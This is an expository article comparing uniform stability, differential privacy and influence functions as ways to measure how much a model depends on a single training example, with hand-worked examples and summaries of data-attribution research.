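# Algorithmic stability, differential privacy and influence functions: how much a model depends on one training example

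## What it means for a model to depend on one training example

A machine learning algorithm takes a dataset of training examples and returns a model, usually a long list of numerical parameters, that makes predictions about new inputs. Researchers in three fields have studied how much such a model depends on any single example. Learning theorists wanted to know when a model that does well on its training data will also do well on new data. They found that it helps if no single example can change the model much, a property they call algorithmic stability. Privacy researchers wanted to publish results computed from sensitive records without exposing anyone's record, so they developed differential privacy, which uses randomness to hide each person's contribution. Statisticians were worried about outliers, so they developed the influence function to estimate how strongly a given observation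 affects a result.

### One example more or less

A training algorithm A turns a dataset S of n examples, z₁, …, zₙ, into a model A(S). Each example usually pairs an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "cat". To measure how much the model depends on one example, we can remove that example, run A again on the rest, and compare some output of the two models. The removal effect is the value of that output without the example minus its value with it. If the output is the error on a test photograph, a positive removal effect means that including the example lowered the error.

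Neighbouring datasets are two datasets that differ in one example, but papers define that difference in different ways. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) replaces one record with another, so both datasets have n records, while *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) adds or removes a record. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a limit on the effect of one removal generally becomes a limit twice as large on the effect of one replacement.

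Measuring dependence on an example also requires choosing which output to compare. It can be the model's parameters, its loss at a test point (a number measuring how wrong the prediction is), or the probability distribution of models that the algorithm might return. Comparing distributions accounts for randomness in training. The starting parameters and the order of the examples often vary with the random seed, so the same data can produce different models. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, warn that the seed alone can change an example's influence significantly. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, report that an example can look decisive after one training run and unimportant after another.

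The definitions below are easier to check by hand on a toy example. The dataset is 100 numbers between 0 and 1, and the model predicts their average for any new number. If the average is 0.3, removing a number x changes it by (0.3 − x)/99, so removing a 0.9 lowers the average by about 0.0061, and removing a 0.3 leaves it unchanged.

It is easy to calculate how much one example changes an average. For a large neural network, calculating this effect exactly may require repeating all of training once for every example of interest. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the problem is NP-complete in the worst case, which means that no efficient general method is known. Researchers therefore try to bound or estimate the effect without retraining.

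### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, gave the definition that most later work uses. An algorithm has uniform stability β if

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β

for every dataset S of size n, every position i and every test point z. Here ℓ is the loss and S∖i is the dataset with example i removed. By going through S∖i as a halfway house, they also show that replacing an example moves the loss by at most 2β.

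For the average, with absolute error as the loss, β is 1/100. The worst dataset consists of ninety-nine zeros and a single one: delete the one and the average falls from 0.01 to 0, and so does the loss at the test point 0. (Replacement also moves the average by at most 1/100 here, so the doubling, though safe, is loose in this case.)

For more useful algorithms, β comes from a proof about the training procedure. The lecture chapter *Algorithmic Stability* derives it for linear prediction with a penalty on large parameters. If the loss never changes faster than the prediction does, then β = C²/(λn), where λ sets the strength of the penalty and C is an upper bound on the length of the input vectors. The model therefore depends less on any one example when there is more data or a heavier penalty.

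β is used to bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data, which gives a sense of how small it needs to be. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable when β shrinks like 1/n. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) notes that the classical bound stops being informative in many common settings once β reaches 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 training examples.

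Bousquet and Elisseeff trace the idea of stability to Rogers and Wagner, who in 1978 studied how much a learned function changes when one training point is removed. Their approach worked for nearest-neighbour classifiers, where the standard theory based on the size of the search space does not help because that size is infinite. Those early results averaged the change over random datasets and test points. Uniform stability uses the maximum change instead, and is the strongest of the notions that Bousquet and Elisseeff compare. Their definition covers only deterministic algorithms; the usual extension to random ones first averages the loss over the algorithm's randomness.

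### Differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, started from a different scene. A trusted server holds sensitive records, somebody sends a query, and the server returns the true answer plus random noise. How much noise is enough? The standard now is (ε, δ) differential privacy, a definition that Dong and colleagues credit jointly to that paper and to a second one from the same year, *Our Data, Ourselves*. An algorithm A satisfies it if

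Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ

for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs. The datasets are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the random choices that the algorithm makes. With ε = 0.1, adding or changing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by about a tenth; with ε = 1 the factor is 2.7. The term δ is a small allowance on top, which practitioners often set below one over the number of records. When δ = 0 the literature speaks of pure differential privacy.

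A useful algorithm needs randomness to meet this condition. If the server in the toy case publishes the exact average, anyone who knows 99 of the numbers can work out the last one.

### Guessing whether the example was used

In membership inference, an attacker sees the output and has to guess whether a particular example was in the training data. In Kulynych and Honkela's version, the attacker is as well informed as possible, knowing the algorithm, the target record and every other record in the dataset, but not whether the target was included.

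The attacker can raise a false alarm, by guessing "used" when the example was absent, or miss, by guessing "not used" when it was present. Guessing by coin flip gives equal detection and false-alarm rates, which *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out is true of any uninformative test. Differential privacy limits how much better an attacker can do. Following Wasserman and Zhou, who first described privacy in these terms, Dong and colleagues show that if the false-alarm rate is α, the detection rate is at most e^ε·α + δ. For ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who tolerates a 5% false-alarm rate detects at most about 14% of the cases in which the example was used.

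This reading also lets researchers test privacy claims. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes privacy auditing, in which researchers run attacks on a fixed pair of inputs and measure how often they succeed. A success rate above what the claimed ε permits refutes the claim, but a lower rate proves little, since a better attack may exist.

Dong and colleagues went further and made the whole relation between the two mistakes the definition of privacy. The trade-off curve f gives, for each false-alarm rate α, the lowest miss rate that any attack can achieve. A perfectly private algorithm has f(α) = 1 − α, the coin-flipper's line, and the further the curve sinks below that line the easier the guessing becomes. One family of curves needs only a single number, μ. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if telling neighbouring datasets apart is at least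 as hard as deciding, from one draw, whether the draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or from one with mean μ, both with variance 1. The formula is

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x.

When μ = 1, an attacker who allows 5% false alarms guesses "used" if the draw exceeds 1.645, because a draw from the mean-0 distribution exceeds that threshold 5% of the time. A draw from the mean-1 distribution exceeds it about 26% of the time, which is the highest rate of correct detection any attack can achieve at 5% false alarms. In the toy case, replacing one number shifts the average by at most 0.01. The server reaches μ = 1 by adding normal noise with standard deviation 0.01 to the average, so that the shift is at most one standard deviation of the noise.

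Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can keep both false alarms and missed detections to 7%, and at μ = 6 the guarantee gives almost no protection. The choice of neighbours matters on this scale too. By their argument for groups of records, an algorithm with μ = 1 for removals is guaranteed only μ = 2 for replacements. At a 5% false alarm rate, μ = 2 allows a 64% detection rate, compared with 26% for μ = 1. A value of μ is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which change it covers.

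Adding the parameter μ to ε and δ is useful because a single (ε, δ) pair can describe an algorithm poorly. An algorithm that satisfies one pair satisfies a whole family of them. According to Kulynych and Honkela's conversions, the same guarantee, μ = 1, corresponds to ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and to ε = 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁸. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) points out that whoever reports the guarantee can therefore pick the δ that makes ε look small.

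Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, show how loosely a single (ε, δ) pair can describe a model's privacy. Their example is an image classifier trained with DP-SGD, the standard private training method, which caps each example's gradient (the direction and size of its pull on the parameters) and adds noise. The exact trade-off curve limits an attacker to a 61% detection rate at a 10% false-alarm rate. The pair with δ = 10⁻⁵, taken alone, guarantees only a limit of 99.95% at the same false-alarm rate.

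They also measured each summary's misfit by how far the exact curve must shift to drop to the reported one. For this training run, the misfit was 0.1% for μ and 21.7% for the (ε, δ) pair. That is a strong case for μ in private deep learning. For the older method of adding Laplace noise, however, plain ε fits slightly better than μ in their comparison, and *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* also warns that μ can be loose when the noise is not Gaussian.

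### The influence function

Stability and privacy both limit the effect an example could have, while the influence function estimates the effect of a given example. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, described it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. If T(F) is the estimate computed from a distribution F, one mixes a small share t of a single observation z into F, divides the resulting change in the estimate by t, and takes the limit as t goes to zero.

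Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the tool to machine learning. Suppose the parameters θ̂ minimise the average loss over the training data. Give one example z a little extra weight w in that average, and the minimum moves at the rate

dθ̂/dw = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. H measures how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum. An example has a large influence if its gradient is large, or if the gradient lies in a direction in which the parameters can move without raising the loss on the other examples much. Examples that the model fits badly tend to have large gradients.

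Deleting z amounts to giving it the extra weight w = −1/n. Multiplying the rate by −1/n therefore approximates the change in the parameters, and one more application of the chain rule gives the approximate removal effect on the loss at a test point:

(1/n) · ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

In the toy case, where the average minimises squared error, the influence of the number 0.9 is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The estimated change in the average from removing it is −0.006, and the true change is −0.0061. Koh and Liang's derivation assumes a twice-differentiable loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum. Neural networks do not have such a loss, and how accurate the approximation is for them is a separate question.

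Hampel's derivative, the influence curve, differs slightly from Koh and Liang's. Cook (1986), a statistician who worked on deleting cases from regressions, objected that the influence curve depends on the true distribution behind the data, and suspected that it did more to hinder than to help the diagnosis of an actual dataset. Koh and Liang evaluate the derivative at the training data, so their version is closer to what Cook wanted.

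### Comparing the three

| | Uniform stability | Differential privacy | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets, or this one? | All datasets of a given size | All datasets | This one |
| All examples, or a named one? | All | All | A named one |
| Which output? | The loss, at any test point | The probability distribution of everything the algorithm releases | The parameters, or a quantity computed from them, such as the loss at one test point |
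| Full removal, or infinitesimal reweighting? | Full removal or replacement | Full removal or replacement | Infinitesimal reweighting, extrapolated to a removal |

Using an answer from one column for a question that belongs to another leads to mistakes. For example, a bound that covers all examples does not rank them. In the toy case, β is 0.01 for both the 0.9 and the 0.3, although removing the 0.9 shifts the average and removing the 0.3 leaves it unchanged. Similarly, a published μ of 1 caps the exposure of everyone in the data but does not show who is close to the cap. Neither number identifies the training examples that influenced a prediction.

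The reverse mistake, treating small influence estimates as a guarantee, is probably more tempting, because an influence estimate is a concrete figure about real data. Hammoudeh and Lowd reproduce a textbook picture of points along the line y = 2x, plus one stray point at x = 5, y = 1.2, which rotates the least-squares line by nearly 90 degrees. An analyst who had computed the influence of each ordinary point before the stray one was added could have found only small values, and those values would have been correct. But the next record could still have changed the line drastically, because least-squares regression puts no limit on the influence of a single point. Even a complete list of influences covers only the examples in this dataset, whereas a privacy guarantee must also hold for people who have not signed up yet.

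The choice of output matters just as much. Publishing the exact average is uniformly stable with β = 0.01, but it offers no meaningful differential privacy, because an attacker who knows the other 99 numbers can tell whether the last one was included (unless it equals their average). Even if the loss changes only slightly, the attacker can detect the change by seeing the output to enough decimal places. Differential privacy does imply stability, though, as the lecture notes *Generalization bounds via stability* point out.

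The derivative in the last row of the table gives a linear approximation of the effect of deleting an example. Deletion is a finite change, so the approximation can be inaccurate. For the average of 100 numbers, it was off by 1%. For the average of two numbers, it would give half the true effect.

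## Estimating what would change if one example were removed

The influence function estimates the effect of removing one training example from the trained model alone, by computing one derivative and solving one system of linear equations. For simple models, we can compare this estimate with the true effect by hand.

### Deriving the estimate

Suppose training minimises a total loss J(θ), which is the sum of the losses ℓ(zᵢ, θ) on the training examples, possibly plus a penalty on large parameters. If one example z gets extra weight w, training minimises J(θ) + w·ℓ(z, θ) instead, and the best parameters θ(w) depend on w. Setting w = 0 gives the original model θ̂, while setting w = −1 cancels the loss on z, which is equivalent to removing z from the training set.

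The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every w

∇J(θ(w)) + w·∇ℓ(z, θ(w)) = 0.

Differentiate this condition with respect to w. The first term gives H·θ′(w), where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of J. The second term is a product, so it gives ∇ℓ(z, θ(w)) plus a piece that still carries the factor w. At w = 0 that piece vanishes, which leaves

H·θ′(0) + ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) = 0, and so θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

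Removing the example moves w by −1, so the estimated change in the parameters is +H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂). (Koh and Liang's version has an extra factor of 1/n because they minimise the average loss. The Hessian of a sum is n times the Hessian of an average, so the two versions agree.)

The output comes in last. If the parameters move by a small amount Δ, the loss at a test point moves by about ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀΔ. The estimated removal effect is therefore

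∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

The same method works for any other smooth output, such as a predicted probability, with that output's gradient replacing the gradient of the test loss. Solving H·s = ∇L(z_test, θ̂) once for the vector s makes it faster to score all the training examples against one test point, because each score then needs only the dot product of s with that example's gradient. Inverting H takes on the order of d³ operations for d parameters, so for larger models Koh and Liang solved the system approximately, using iterative methods that take on the order of n·d operations.

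### A regression with five points

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large parameters. Take one feature x, no intercept, and the five examples (1,2), (1,2), (2,3), (2,4) and (4,3). The model predicts θx, and training minimises

½ Σ (y − θx)² + 2θ².

The derivative of this objective is θ(Σx² + 4) − Σxy. Since Σx² = 26 and Σxy = 30, the Hessian is 30 and the minimum is at θ = 1.

The gradient of one example's loss is −x(y − θx). For (2,4) that is −2 × (4 − 2) = −4, and for (4,3) it is −4 × (3 − 4) = +4. The influence function divides these gradients by 30, so it predicts that removing (2,4) changes θ by −0.133 and removing (4,3) changes it by +0.133.

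Refitting without (2,4) gives a slope of 22/26, a change of −0.154. Refitting without (4,3) gives 18/14, a change of +0.286. So the influence function estimates changes of equal size for the two examples, but removing (4,3) actually changes the slope nearly twice as much as removing (2,4).

The table also includes a test point, (2, 1), where the model predicts 2. The loss there is ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5, and its gradient is 2. The leverage column is explained below.

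| Removed example | Leverage | Change in θ: estimate | Change in θ: true | Change in test loss: estimate | Change in test loss: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2), either copy | 0.033 | −0.033 | −0.034 | −0.067 | −0.067 |
| (2,3) | 0.133 | −0.067 | −0.077 | −0.133 | −0.142 |
| (2,4) | 0.133 | −0.133 | −0.154 | −0.267 | −0.260 |
| (4,3) | 0.533 | +0.133 | +0.286 | +0.267 | +0.735 |

Three of the rows look fine. In the last, the true increase in the test loss is almost three times the estimate.

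### Leverage and the Newton step

The derivation held the curvature of the loss fixed, but removing an example also removes its contribution to the curvature. In this regression, an example adds x² to the Hessian, so (4,3) contributes 16 of the total 30. Without it, the curvature is 14, and the same gradient of 4 moves the slope by 4/14 = 0.286 instead of 4/30 = 0.133.

An example's leverage h is its share of the curvature, here x²/30. Removing the example leaves 1 − h of the curvature, so the influence estimate is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − h). This factor is 1/(1 − 0.133) = 1.154 for (2,4) and 1/(1 − 0.533) = 2.143 for (4,3). Multiplying the estimates by these factors gives the true changes, −0.154 and +0.286.

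The same factor appears with many features. Leverage is then h = xᵀH⁻¹x, and removing the example changes the Hessian to H − xxᵀ. A standard formula for inverting such a matrix, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives

(H − xxᵀ)⁻¹ x = H⁻¹x / (1 − h).

The example's gradient is a multiple of x, so the influence estimate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage. Leverage depends on the inputs, not the label. Influence alone can therefore understate the effect of an example that the model appears to fit well. The fitted line misses the point (4,3) by only 1, half as much as it misses (2,4), because (4,3) has pulled the line towards it. When the line is refitted without (4,3), it misses that point by 2.14.

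The correction computes a Newton step. Newton's method minimises a function by fitting a parabola to it at the current point and moving to the parabola's minimum. Starting from θ̂, one such step on the loss over the remaining examples moves the parameters by (H − Hᵢ)⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂), where Hᵢ is the removed example's contribution to the Hessian. The ridge regression loss is already a parabola, so the step gives exactly the retrained model. For other losses the step is an approximation, but it still accounts for the curvature lost when the example is removed.

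The correction makes the parameters exact here, but does not by itself make the test loss exact. Scaling up the predicted 0.267 for (4,3) gives 0.571, still short of the true 0.735. The remaining 0.163 comes from the test loss, which curves upwards as θ moves away from the best value for that test point. Evaluating the test loss at the corrected parameters, rather than multiplying by its gradient, removes this error. Ignoring the curvature can also offset the error from leaving out the leverage factor. For (2,4), the uncorrected estimate of −0.267 is close to the true −0.260 only because these two errors nearly cancel.

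### How large the error is in practice

In a linear regression with no penalty, the leverages of all n examples add up to d, the number of parameters. A penalty makes the sum smaller, so the average leverage is at most d/n. An analyst can use this bound to judge when the influence function may be inadequate. A model with 512 features and 40,000 examples has an average leverage of at most 0.013, and the influence function is probably adequate for a typical example. With 512 features and 1,600 examples, the bound is 0.32.

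*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) uses this correction to estimate the effect of removing a group of examples. It replaces each example's influence with the leave-one-out Newton step for that example, then adds up the steps for the group. In logistic regression, which predicts the probability ŷ of a label, each example's leverage includes an additional factor ŷ(1 − ŷ), so an example whose label the model is nearly certain about has little leverage. Once the ordinary influences are available, calculating the correction factors takes almost no additional computation.

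They tested the method on logistic regressions that told dogs from fish, cats from dogs, trucks from cars, spam from ordinary email, and natural from artificial sounds. The inputs were mostly features from pretrained networks, with 512 to 3,294 features per example, and the training sets had 1,600 to 9,600 examples. They removed 0.1% to 5% of the training data, choosing examples at random, in clusters of similar examples, or from those with the highest influence. Then they refitted each model and compared the actual changes in test predictions, test loss and training loss with the predicted ones.

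In their plots, the rescaled estimates lie close to the line of perfect prediction in nearly every case, while ordinary influence usually underestimates the true effect. Two comparisons suggest that leverage is the cause. When they shrank a dataset of film reviews while keeping 512 features, ordinary influence became less accurate and the rescaled version stayed accurate. On the dog and fish images, which have more features (2,048) than examples (1,800), ordinary influence was accurate only under a strong penalty, which keeps leverages small. The rescaled estimates were visibly off for the sound clips and for some of the smallest review datasets.

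These results also limit a common defence of influence functions, that they get the ranking right even if the sizes are wrong. Koh, Ang and colleagues reported in 2019 that influence tends to underestimate the effect of removing a group but still correlates with it, and they could not fully explain why. Rubinstein and Hopkins explain that when most examples have similar leverages, the missing factor is nearly constant and so preserves the order, but the order can change when leverages differ. In their cat and dog experiment, the factor varied so much between groups selected in different ways that influence ranked the groups in the wrong order.

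Summing individual Newton steps only approximates the effect of removing a group, because each point's leverage depends on which other points are removed. In the five-point example, this sum is more accurate than the sum of influences for one pair and less accurate for another. Removing (2,3) and (2,4) together changes θ by −0.273, while their influences sum to −0.200 and their individual Newton steps to −0.231. Removing (2,4) and (4,3) together leaves θ at exactly 1. Their influences correctly sum to zero, but their individual Newton steps sum to +0.132. A Newton step computed for the pair gives the right answer in both cases, but it needs a new Hessian for every group, so few people use it at scale.

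Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how these errors grow. Their main case is logistic regression on n examples with d normally distributed features, from which someone removes k examples, where both k and d are small compared with √n. For randomly chosen examples, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the typical errors in the parameters are

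- Newton step: kd/n²
- influence function: (k^{3/2}d^{1/2} + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n².

For a single removal, the Newton step's error is of order d/n² and the influence function's is of order d^{3/2}/n², which is about √d times larger, or ten times larger for 100 features. The effect itself is of size √d/n in this setting, so the influence function's relative error is about d/n, which is the average leverage. The Newton step's advantage shrinks when someone picks the removed examples to make the error as large as possible. If k is also much larger than d, both the Newton step's error and its distance from the influence estimate are of order k²/n², and the rates no longer show that either method is more accurate.

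Earlier guarantees for both methods required the loss to be strongly curved everywhere, which excludes logistic regression because its curvature fades towards zero as the parameters grow. The new analysis requires curvature only near the point where the Newton step lands. It also led Rubinstein and Hopkins to a second correction for large random groups. They multiply the sum of rescaled influences by n/(n − k), since removing a fraction of the data at random removes about the same fraction of the curvature in every direction. On synthetic data and on the film reviews, this version was about as accurate as the full Newton step and clearly more accurate than a single rescaling, especially for large removals.

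### What goes wrong in neural networks

Everything so far relied on the loss having one minimum and on training reaching it. Neither holds for a deep network. Many sets of parameters usually fit the training data equally well, and where training ends up depends on where it started. Engineers also commonly stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient at the final parameters is not zero, but the derivation requires it to be zero. The Hessian at such a point can have directions of zero curvature, in which case H⁻¹ does not exist, or negative curvature, in which case the point is not a minimum.

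To deal with the last problem, practitioners first replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and drops the curvature of the network itself. For the usual losses, this matrix never has negative curvature. They then add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping, so that the inverse exists. Damping mainly reduces the contribution of directions with low curvature. With λ = 0.001, a direction of curvature 0.0001 contributes one-eleventh as much to the estimate as it would without damping, while the contribution of a direction of curvature 1 hardly changes.

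Basu, Pope and Feizi compared such estimates with retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021). They found that the estimates' accuracy varied strongly with the network's width and depth, the penalty on large parameters, the solver and even the test point. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues divided the disagreement between the estimates and retraining into five parts and measured how far each part moved the network's outputs on the training data.

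Two of the five parts are errors, one from the linear approximation and one from solving the linear system iteratively. Both were small. Most of the disagreement came from the other three, which Bae and colleagues call gaps because each reflects a difference in what is being computed. Retraining usually starts from the original random parameters, whereas a derivative describes movement away from the trained ones. Damping adds a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, which retraining lacks. Retraining may also continue past the point where the original run stopped.

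The five-point regression shows how large that last gap can be. Gradient descent that starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.01 reaches θ = 0.51 after two steps. If we stop there, remove (4,3) and continue training until the loss stops falling, the slope rises to 1.286, a change of +0.776. Continuing to train with (4,3) included would have raised the slope by 0.49, so only 0.286 of the change is due to the missing example. Bae and colleagues consider such extra training a nuisance, and argue that an estimate that excludes its effect is more useful than the result of retraining.

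They also identified the question that a damped Gauss–Newton estimate does answer, and named the answer the proximal Bregman response function. Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped. The response function returns the parameters that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ D(fᵢ(θ), fᵢ(θˢ)) − (1/n)·ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here fᵢ(θ) is the network's output on training example i, and D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far that output has moved from its value in the trained network, on a scale set by the loss. The middle term pushes the loss on z up. The formula therefore describes starting from the trained network and making it fit z worse, while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to what they were. The definition makes sense even for a network that has far more parameters than it needs and was not trained to convergence.

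Bae and colleagues trained five networks on a tenth of the MNIST handwritten digits. For each network, they removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and used influence functions to estimate the change in test loss. The correlations between these estimates and the results of retraining from the original starting point ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, while the correlations with the response function ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. For LeNet, a small network, the correlation with the response function was 0.93 but the rank correlation was only 0.52, so the estimates matched the sizes of the changes better than their order. With only 20 removals per network, the individual figures are rough, but the difference between the two sets of correlations is far too large to be due to chance.

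Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in neural networks accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining without an example. They show that this estimate works well for finding mislabelled examples. But it does not establish whether a model would have made the same prediction had it never trained on a certain document, because the response function starts from a network that did train on it.

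Grosse, Bae and colleagues adopted this reinterpretation for language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), and *Steering by Influence* (2026) still uses a damped Gauss–Newton matrix and describes the result as the exact influence on the response function. The original formula is still criticized. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it performs poorly in practice, partly because a trained network is hardly ever at a minimum.

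### Differentiating through training

Another way to get the derivative does not require a minimum. Training is a sequence of updates, and the example's weight appears in the formula for each one. Applying the chain rule to every update in turn therefore gives the derivative of the final model with respect to that weight.

The two-step run on the five points is short enough to do this by hand. Write s for the derivative of θ with respect to the weight of (4,3). It starts at zero, and each update changes it to

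s_new = (1 − 0.01 × 30)·s − 0.01 × (16θ − 12),

where 16θ − 12 is the gradient of the loss on (4,3). With θ = 0 the first update gives s = 0.12. With θ = 0.3 the second gives s = 0.156. The estimated removal effect is thus −0.156. Repeating the same two steps without (4,3) ends at 0.335 instead of 0.51, a true effect of −0.175. The classical formula, applied at θ = 0.51, gives −0.128. Notice the sign. In the fully trained model, removing (4,3) raises the slope, but in the model that stopped after two steps it lowers it, because early in training all five examples are still pulling the slope up from zero. Which effect an example has can depend on when training stopped.

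For a network with millions of parameters, carrying a separate s forward for every training example would be impractical. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead starts with the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters and works backwards through the training run. At each update, it reloads the training state and the batch of examples used there, adds that update's contribution to each example's score, and passes the gradient to the previous update. One backward pass gives the exact derivative for every training example. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so an algorithm called REPLAY saves a few and recomputes the rest. For T training steps, it needs on the order of T·log T further steps and keeps about log T states in memory.

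To test the method, they trained a ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on the 50,000 labelled training photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. They then retrained it many times, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the photographs, and compared the order of the resulting test losses with the predicted order. The rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on instructions and answers. There the rank correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The earlier methods were TRAK, which works with randomly compressed gradients, and EK-FAC, a refined approximation of the curvature matrix.

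This large gap suggests that the weak results of previous years came mostly from approximating the derivative badly. When computed exactly, the derivative predicts very well how a network changes when a small part of its training data is removed. However, Ilyas and Engstrom hold the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, so the scores describe one specific training run. A later section discusses how much they would differ in another run. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to the examples' weights, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the result. Many standard training recipes don't meet this requirement and have to be modified. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores leave out the examples' influence during those steps.

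The other limit is computation. Each test point needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 test image, this took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But their running time barely rises with the number of test points, so they are faster for thousands of test points.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, try to reduce the computation. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can return the scores for any weighted combination of test losses. They choose a limited number of combinations and reconstruct the individual scores from those. With 500 CIFAR-10 test images and 100 backward passes, their best method for predicting removals reached an average rank correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.36 for random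 combinations and 0.91 for the full set of 500 passes. The best method therefore reached about half the full correlation with a fifth of the computation, which makes it useful for a first look but hardly a replacement for the full set.

### Checking scores against retraining

The comparison with retrained models that these papers use has a name, the linear datamodeling score. To compute it for one test point:

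1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, each containing a fixed share of the examples, say 1%.
2. For each subset, retrain the model without it and record the test loss.
3. Predict the change in each case by adding up the estimated removal effects of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes across the subsets.

The method's score is the average correlation over test points. A value of 1 means that the estimates put all the subsets in the right order, and a value near 0 means that they don't help predict the results of retraining. Chen and colleagues retrained 300 models for each share of the data removed. With only 20 subsets, even useless scores commonly produce positive or negative correlations of 0.2 or more by chance. If the scores describe one run, the retraining runs should use the same starting parameters and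 data order as that run. Otherwise, some of the differences between the retrained models come from the random seed, and no attribution method can predict those differences.

The linear datamodeling score compares only ranks, so it can be high even when the predicted changes are the wrong size. In the five-point example, there are ten ways to remove two points. If we add up the ordinary influence estimates for each pair, the predicted changes in the loss at (2,1) are in the same order as the true ones, so the score is a perfect 1. Yet for the pair (2,3) and (4,3), the predicted increase is 0.133 and the true one is 0.48. A plot of predicted against actual changes, with the same units on both axes, reveals such errors because accurate predictions lie along the diagonal. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the TRAK and EK-FAC predictions to plot them alongside the true losses, because the raw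 values were of the wrong order of magnitude.

It also helps to repeat the test with larger subsets. A derivative is most accurate for small changes, so the score should fall gradually as more data is removed. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, exact differentiation through training scored 0.91 when they removed 1% of the images and 0.78 when they removed 5%. When they fine-tuned a small language model on short stories, the score stayed above 0.99 at both levels. How far one can extrapolate evidently depends on the model and the data, so one can't assume that a score measured at 1% will hold when a fifth of the dataset is removed.

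Tests on random subsets can also miss errors about individual examples. One per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 500 images, and a method can predict the combined effect of 500 typical images while misjudging a particular one with high leverage. Analysts usually want to know about the examples at the top of the list, or about a cluster of near-duplicates, and the leverages of these examples differ most from the average. Rubinstein and Hopkins found the wrong ordering of cat and dog images only because they had included groups selected by similarity and by influence. So anyone who makes a claim about specific examples should also remove those examples, retrain, and compare the change with the prediction. For a single example in a large network, the change may be smaller than the differences between random seeds, and detecting it then requires training several models with the example and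 several without it.

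## What stability and privacy guarantees say about a single example

A differential privacy guarantee limits the effect of every training example, including those nobody has tested, and the limit is known before training. Whether the limit is low enough to be useful depends on ε.

### From ε to a limit on the removal effect

An (ε, δ)-private algorithm A is random, so its loss on a test point varies from run to run. We therefore bound the difference between its average loss when trained on a dataset S and its average loss when trained on a neighbouring dataset S′, assuming the loss always lies between 0 and 1.

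Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *Learning with Differential Privacy*, give a short proof. Let E be the set of models that A is more likely to return on S than on S′. Write b for the probability that A(S) falls in E, and a for the probability that A(S′) does. Going from S′ to S moves an amount b − a of probability into E. The average loss rises most if every model in E has loss 1 and every other model has loss 0, and then it rises by exactly b − a. Privacy requires b ≤ e^ε·a + δ, so

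b − a ≤ (e^ε − 1)·a + δ ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ.

Swapping S and S′ covers the case where the loss falls, so the algorithm is uniformly stable with constant e^ε − 1 + δ. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* that this bound is vacuous once ε passes ln(2 − δ), or about 0.69, because a loss between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1.

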